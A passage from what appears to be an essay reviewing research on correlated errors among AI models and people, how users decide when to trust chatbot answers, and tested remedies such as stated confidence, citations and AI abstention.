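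With a correlation of 0.2, 25 people count as 25 ÷ 5.8, or about 4. Adding more people hardly helps, because no crowd can count as more than 1 ÷ r, which here is 5. This is what happens to the 25 people who are each right 60% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number | Majority right about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 85% |
| 0.02 | 17 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 67% |

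By this estimate, a correlation of just 0.02 is enough to wipe out the crowd's lead over the model.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rule of thumb for votes, and it can be badly wrong when people's shared mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. Suppose people are right 65% of the time on 90 ordinary questions and 15% of the time on 10 misleading ones, again averaging 60%. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.09, so by the formula even a huge crowd is equivalent to 11 independent people, who would get about 75 questions right. A huge crowd would actually get all 90 ordinary questions right and all 10 misleading ones wrong. It would beat the model overall, but on the misleading questions a user would be better off listening to almost anyone who disagreed with the majority.

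### Whether different models make the same mistakes

People in Barton could try to solve their problem by using chatbots from several companies, which helps more if those chatbots fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

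Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy affected this agreement more than sharing a company did.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same one. Both leaderboards also use questions from the MMLU family of exams, and MMLU's answer key contains errors. If two good models give the same correct answer to a question the key has wrong, they count as sharing a mistake, which would make the most accurate models look more alike than they are. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues found the same trend when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

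Recent studies still find shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer a teammate's hidden rules or habits in cooperative tasks. The error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. So when one copy was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time with the weaker model and about four times in five with the stronger one. The stronger model is clearly more reliable, but asking it again is less likely to reveal a mistake.

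### Pooling the answers of several models

In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues pooled the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy between the pooled forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. But 31 questions are too few to show that the two groups are equally accurate.

In later studies, pools of models rarely did better than their best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if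 their errors had been independent.

Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on three tasks of this kind. This suggests that people's mistakes are less alike than models', but the comparison favours people because the official answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A misreading shared by most people therefore counted as correct, while models that all rejected it counted as sharing an error.

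Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reached a similar conclusion with 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted, so no vote among them could have got those problems right. For 98.4% of the questions on the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best model was right on 90.5%.

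Forecasting bots show the same weakness. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the ten best. The ten-bot team scored −0.26, while the team of all 274 scored −12.08. The gap doesn't show how much shared mistakes hurt the larger teams, because the bots added to them were also weaker forecasters.

Beating the best model is a demanding standard for a majority vote, because a user often doesn't know which model is best for her question. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so following their majority would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking one at random.

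As the example of Priya and her brother showed, agreement adds little when two reasoners tend to make the same mistakes. A user usually can't tell whether chatbots do, because a panel that is unanimously wrong looks just like one that is unanimously right, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. When two chatbots contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, however correlated their errors are. That is a reason to look further, but the majority may still be right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions.

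### People share mistakes too

Defenders of the comparison with ordinary people can reply that real towns are unlike Ashby. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes that people watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases. Party loyalty and culture also lead people to share mistakes. A real town is more likely to contain a few large groups whose members make the same mistakes than 1,000 people who each make their own. Beaumaster and Schrater also found that people err together more often than they would if their errors were independent, though to a lesser degree than models.

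This reply is strong. In the table above, the crowd beats the model only if its members' errors are almost uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.2, the majority's accuracy would rise from about 67% to 80% if everyone switched to the model. Pooled human judgment can still be good. The small lay crowds nearly matched professional fact-checkers, but those crowds were politically balanced and each member rated the articles separately, which is not how most people get their opinions.

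It is harder to measure whether models' errors are more alike than people's on contested questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But the human figure comes from other research. Spiro also defines error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception.

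Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models. This finding rests on only five topics, but it would be expected if models learned their biases from human writing. If so, a chatbot would often fail to correct the mistakes most common among its users.

Another reply is that developers can correct a model for everyone at once. If a million people believe a myth about vaccines, someone has to persuade them one by one, while a single update can stop a chatbot from repeating it. This is an advantage when someone knows about the mistake. But nobody in Barton disagrees with the chatbot, so some people there would have to check things for themselves before anyone could ask for a correction. A bad update would also mislead everyone at once. And when people disagree about which answer is the mistake, developers who can correct the model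 for everyone can also decide the dispute for them.

### Whether AI use makes opinions more alike

Most research on this concerns writing and creative work. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found that their work became slightly more alike in meaning. Similar wording doesn't always mean similar ideas, though. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle and found that the code had become more alike in its wording, but found no evidence that the contestants' approaches had.

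There is less evidence about opinions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. Their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which using a model also influenced the views people expressed. If many people use models with the same slant, this should bring their opinions closer together, whereas a chatbot that flatters each user would push them further apart.

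It isn't always bad for people's beliefs to become more alike. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who read an AI's answers while checking facts held stronger beliefs afterwards. If the answers were right, this was an improvement. Measuring only how similar people's beliefs are doesn't show whether they learned a fact or picked up a shared mistake.

Some researchers simulate whole groups. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew a group's opinions towards the middle. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated people converged on a similar view when they consulted an authority informed of the group's beliefs. However, simulated groups might converge more easily than real ones when language models stand in for people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models agreed with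 each other about what matters in a text several times more than they agreed with human readers.

Spiro looked for the effect in real forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than one would expect from people learning about the events. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably harder to sway than most people. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that experiments on AI and uniformity usually cover single sessions or limited samples. Such experiments can't show what years of asking the same few chatbots would do to public opinion.

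Sharing an AI adviser can even make people's mistakes more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants diagnosed cancer with or without an AI's help. Those who had help during the task scored 26 on a measure of shared errors, while those who never had help scored 47. People with help during the task were also more accurate, and pooling their diagnoses brought a larger gain. The AI may have removed mistakes that many of them would have made, leaving errors that differed from person to person. That could not happen in Barton, because everyone there accepts every answer.

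## How people decide when to trust an AI answer

Unlike the residents of Barton, real users accept some answers and reject others, which helps them only if they can tell which ones are wrong. In the earlier example with routine questions and traps, that ability added nine right answers per 100. Most experiments suggest that people are not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several ways to measure how much people rely on an AI. Counting how often their answers match the AI's is simple, but it includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the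 weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If Lena guesses that a town has 20,000 residents, a chatbot says 40,000, and she settles on 25,000, the weight she gave its advice is 0.25. This number doesn't show whether she was right to move, so researchers have to look at right and wrong advice separately. Someone who accepts everything will do perfectly when the advice is right and terribly when it is wrong.

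### Judging an answer by how it is written

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but chatbot users don't normally see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with readers' confidence. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from MMLU for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and from a trivia collection for a small version of GPT-4o. These are the AUROC figures, where 0.5 is chance:

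| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better than other readers.

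Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this error is a poor guide to everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only about half of the study's MMLU questions correctly, so a reader who expected their usual performance would have been too optimistic.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

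The length of an answer is probably a better clue to whether it's right when it comes from a person than when it comes from an AI, because someone who half remembers a physics lesson will struggle to talk about it fluently for a minute. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models' explanations may be too convincing because developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

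Confident wording has a similar effect. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong on exam questions when they sounded certain. These are the results for GPT-4o:

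| Language | People relied on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates how often a confidently worded answer will be both wrong and relied on, by multiplying the first two figures. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. So a developer can't assume that "I think" will make users equally cautious in every language.

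Multiplying the two figures assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That had to be true in this experiment, because participants never saw the answers. Outside the experiment, someone who reads "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney" may recognize the error and not rely on the answer. Confident phrases also may not be the main problem, since Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements that don't mention certainty, and that models rarely express doubt unless asked.

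### Generalising from one answer to the next

Someone who can't judge an answer directly may consider how the chatbot has done on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of reasoning. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

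For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's confidence that it would answer the other correctly. For example, they didn't treat a right answer about a television sitcom as evidence of skill at arithmetic. When they did generalise, they often assumed that a model's abilities are related in the same way as a person's. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players swapping places in a football team, then failed a nearly identical question. It also calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made participants more confident that the model would get the second question right.

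Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how misplaced trust can make a stronger model worse for its user. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She soon sees that A is useless for calculus, so she uses it only for arithmetic and gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. B impresses her, so she uses it for everything and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

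If each right answer gains her one point and each wrong answer loses her c points, she scores 100 with A and 200 − 100c with B. B is better for her if c is less than 1 and worse if it is more than 1. For drafting quiz questions she should choose B, but for calculating drug doses she would be safer with A, even though B correctly answers every question that A does.

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model is worth relying on only when the chance that it is right is above c ÷ (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations at different thresholds. GPT-4 had the best score at 50% (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379).

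The second result is weaker than it sounds. Alpaca, a much less capable model than GPT-4, had the best score at the 99% threshold, but only by 0.013. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, on average. The scores therefore mean that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. They don't reflect how many wrong answers each model gives, and GPT-4 gives fewer. People's expectations were also predicted by a computer model from the survey data. The result does show that GPT-4's greater ability hadn't made its mistakes any easier to anticipate.

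In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) find that people mispredict which mistakes AI will make partly because they assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. The researchers gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests to adults and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

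Other participants then predicted the results. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a random person's chance of success by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2 points, though ChatGPT's real success rate hardly changed. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. That would make sense for a student, since one who can't add probably can't do algebra either.

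In a further experiment, 117 people chose repeatedly between an AI and a human for easy and hard problems. The AI was right 66% of the time on both kinds, while the human was right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best choice was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, which gives 72% right on average, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout. After 60 choices with feedback, participants made a final choice for each kind. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", only 15% chose it for both kinds and 73% made the best choice.

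The same assumption can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a mistake a person might make, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Of the participants who saw bizarre mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a bizarre mistake was a poor reason to give up on it.

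People may also be slow to correct such assumptions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they aren't. But how hard people find a task helped predict whether the models that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested would get it wrong. Now that the best models rarely fail at simple tasks, the assumption may do their users less harm than it did in 2023.

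### Saying "I don't know"

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can still suspend judgment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this when an AI is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI called Step 3.5 Flash.

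In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those with it declined 3% of the time. Across the experiments' unpaid conditions, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show how chatbots normally affect their users' accuracy, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI got wrong almost every time. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of them right. The researchers argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly when they were willing to follow the advice, since it was usually wrong. This seems too harsh, because the participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen this way. If a chatbot has usually been right about films, it is reasonable to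 accept its answer rather than say "I don't know".

More worryingly, people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must have replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. They had read or watched something the AI hadn't, which is the kind of independent reason that Lange thinks should make users hesitate.

Three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, where they got a reminder of these terms with every question, they asked for the AI's advice 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 without payment. Accuracy with the AI rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%.

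Even paid participants with the AI did far worse than they could have. Those without it were right 27% of the time, declined to answer 41% of the time and were wrong 32% of the time, so they lost about 3 cents on average over six questions. Those with the AI were wrong about 76% of the time and lost about 36 cents. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as in many search engines, people declined only 1% of the time when unpaid and 7% when paid.

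### Learning from an AI's track record

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an AI's record over a series of conversations. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with them on a question they had felt unsure about.

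The students were less likely to follow a model that had been wrong before. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the answer of the model that had always been right and 80% that of the model with a mixed record, but 61% still adopted the answer of the model that had been wrong all four times. The students weren't significantly more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got feedback followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. They apparently couldn't tell whether a model was helpful from the conversations alone, even though they discussed several questions with the same model.

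The unhelpful model was an extreme case, because the researchers had instructed it to argue persuasively for false answers. Ordinary chatbots are right far more often. Still, users get no more feedback on most contested claims than these participants had. Jones and colleagues mention historical, interpersonal and political questions, many of which never get a decisive answer.

The evidence on whether people trust AI more than other people is mixed. In one experiment, AI advisers persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which 291 Americans saw news headlines labelled as checked by either an AI or people, and trusted the two equally. Participants considered AI better at spotting suspicious wording and people better at comparing evidence from several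 sources. They thought of machines as objective but lacking human judgment, and the two stereotypes cancelled out.

Trusting AI and human fact-checkers equally is right only if they are equally reliable, which the study didn't test. People's beliefs about what each does well could help them choose which to trust for a given task, but these beliefs seem to come from stereotypes. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence from multiple sources, the task participants preferred to leave to humans.

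### When AI advice helps and when people resist it

People can rely too much on AI and still benefit greatly from it overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected nearly five mistakes for every one they introduced.

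Physicians switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 35% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they had medical training to help them judge it. The laypeople in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

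*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a clearer case of too little trust. The AI was right on 75% of trials, and overruling it was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. These participants would have done better to accept every answer. By Raz's argument, people should defer in this way when their doubts don't track the authority's errors.

Some people resist an AI even when they could know it is better than they are. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which users hesitated to accept predictions from models substantially more accurate than people, and explanations didn't solve the problem. The review also cites studies in which people with AI help checked facts less and did worse on medical questions. Telling everyone to trust AI less, or more, would therefore help some users and harm others.

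### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to include the model's confidence in its answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. To simulate a chatbot whose wording reflected its confidence, the researchers then used only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's own.

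But their decisions didn't get more accurate. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one, and the experiment required them to choose an answer. Outside the laboratory, a user could put off deciding or look elsewhere, so expressing uncertainty in words may be more useful than this result suggests.

People don't always make good use of an AI's stated confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave people an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive, with five levels of confidence. The AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. People wrongly rejected its confident verdicts that someone was lying. Perhaps they were unwilling to call someone a liar based on an AI's verdict. If so, a more precise confidence figure wouldn't change their minds.

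Citing sources can make users more likely to accept an AI's answer without helping them tell whether it is right. When physicians thought at least one of the model's citations supported its answer, they adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%, so when they thought a citation supported the answer, they followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. The citations may not have caused all of this, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

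*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar effect from how advice was presented. Some ways of displaying it made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, their accuracy still improved.

Another option is for an AI to stay silent on some questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. A total of 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help and never learned whether they were right. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions. The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two:

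| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention by the AI made self-rated experts more receptive to its advice, apparently because they found it tiring to keep comparing that advice with their own views. Everyone else became less receptive, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Switching to the AI's recommendation didn't always improve a decision, because each problem had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to people who had already chosen the other. Still, an exploratory analysis suggested that the self-rated experts' decisions became more accurate.

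All the advice in this experiment was right. The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. A real system that abstained when unsure could also give better advice on average, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. The self-rated experts became more trusting even though its abstentions gave no information about the AI's reliability. An AI that abstains on the wrong questions might gain their trust just as easily.
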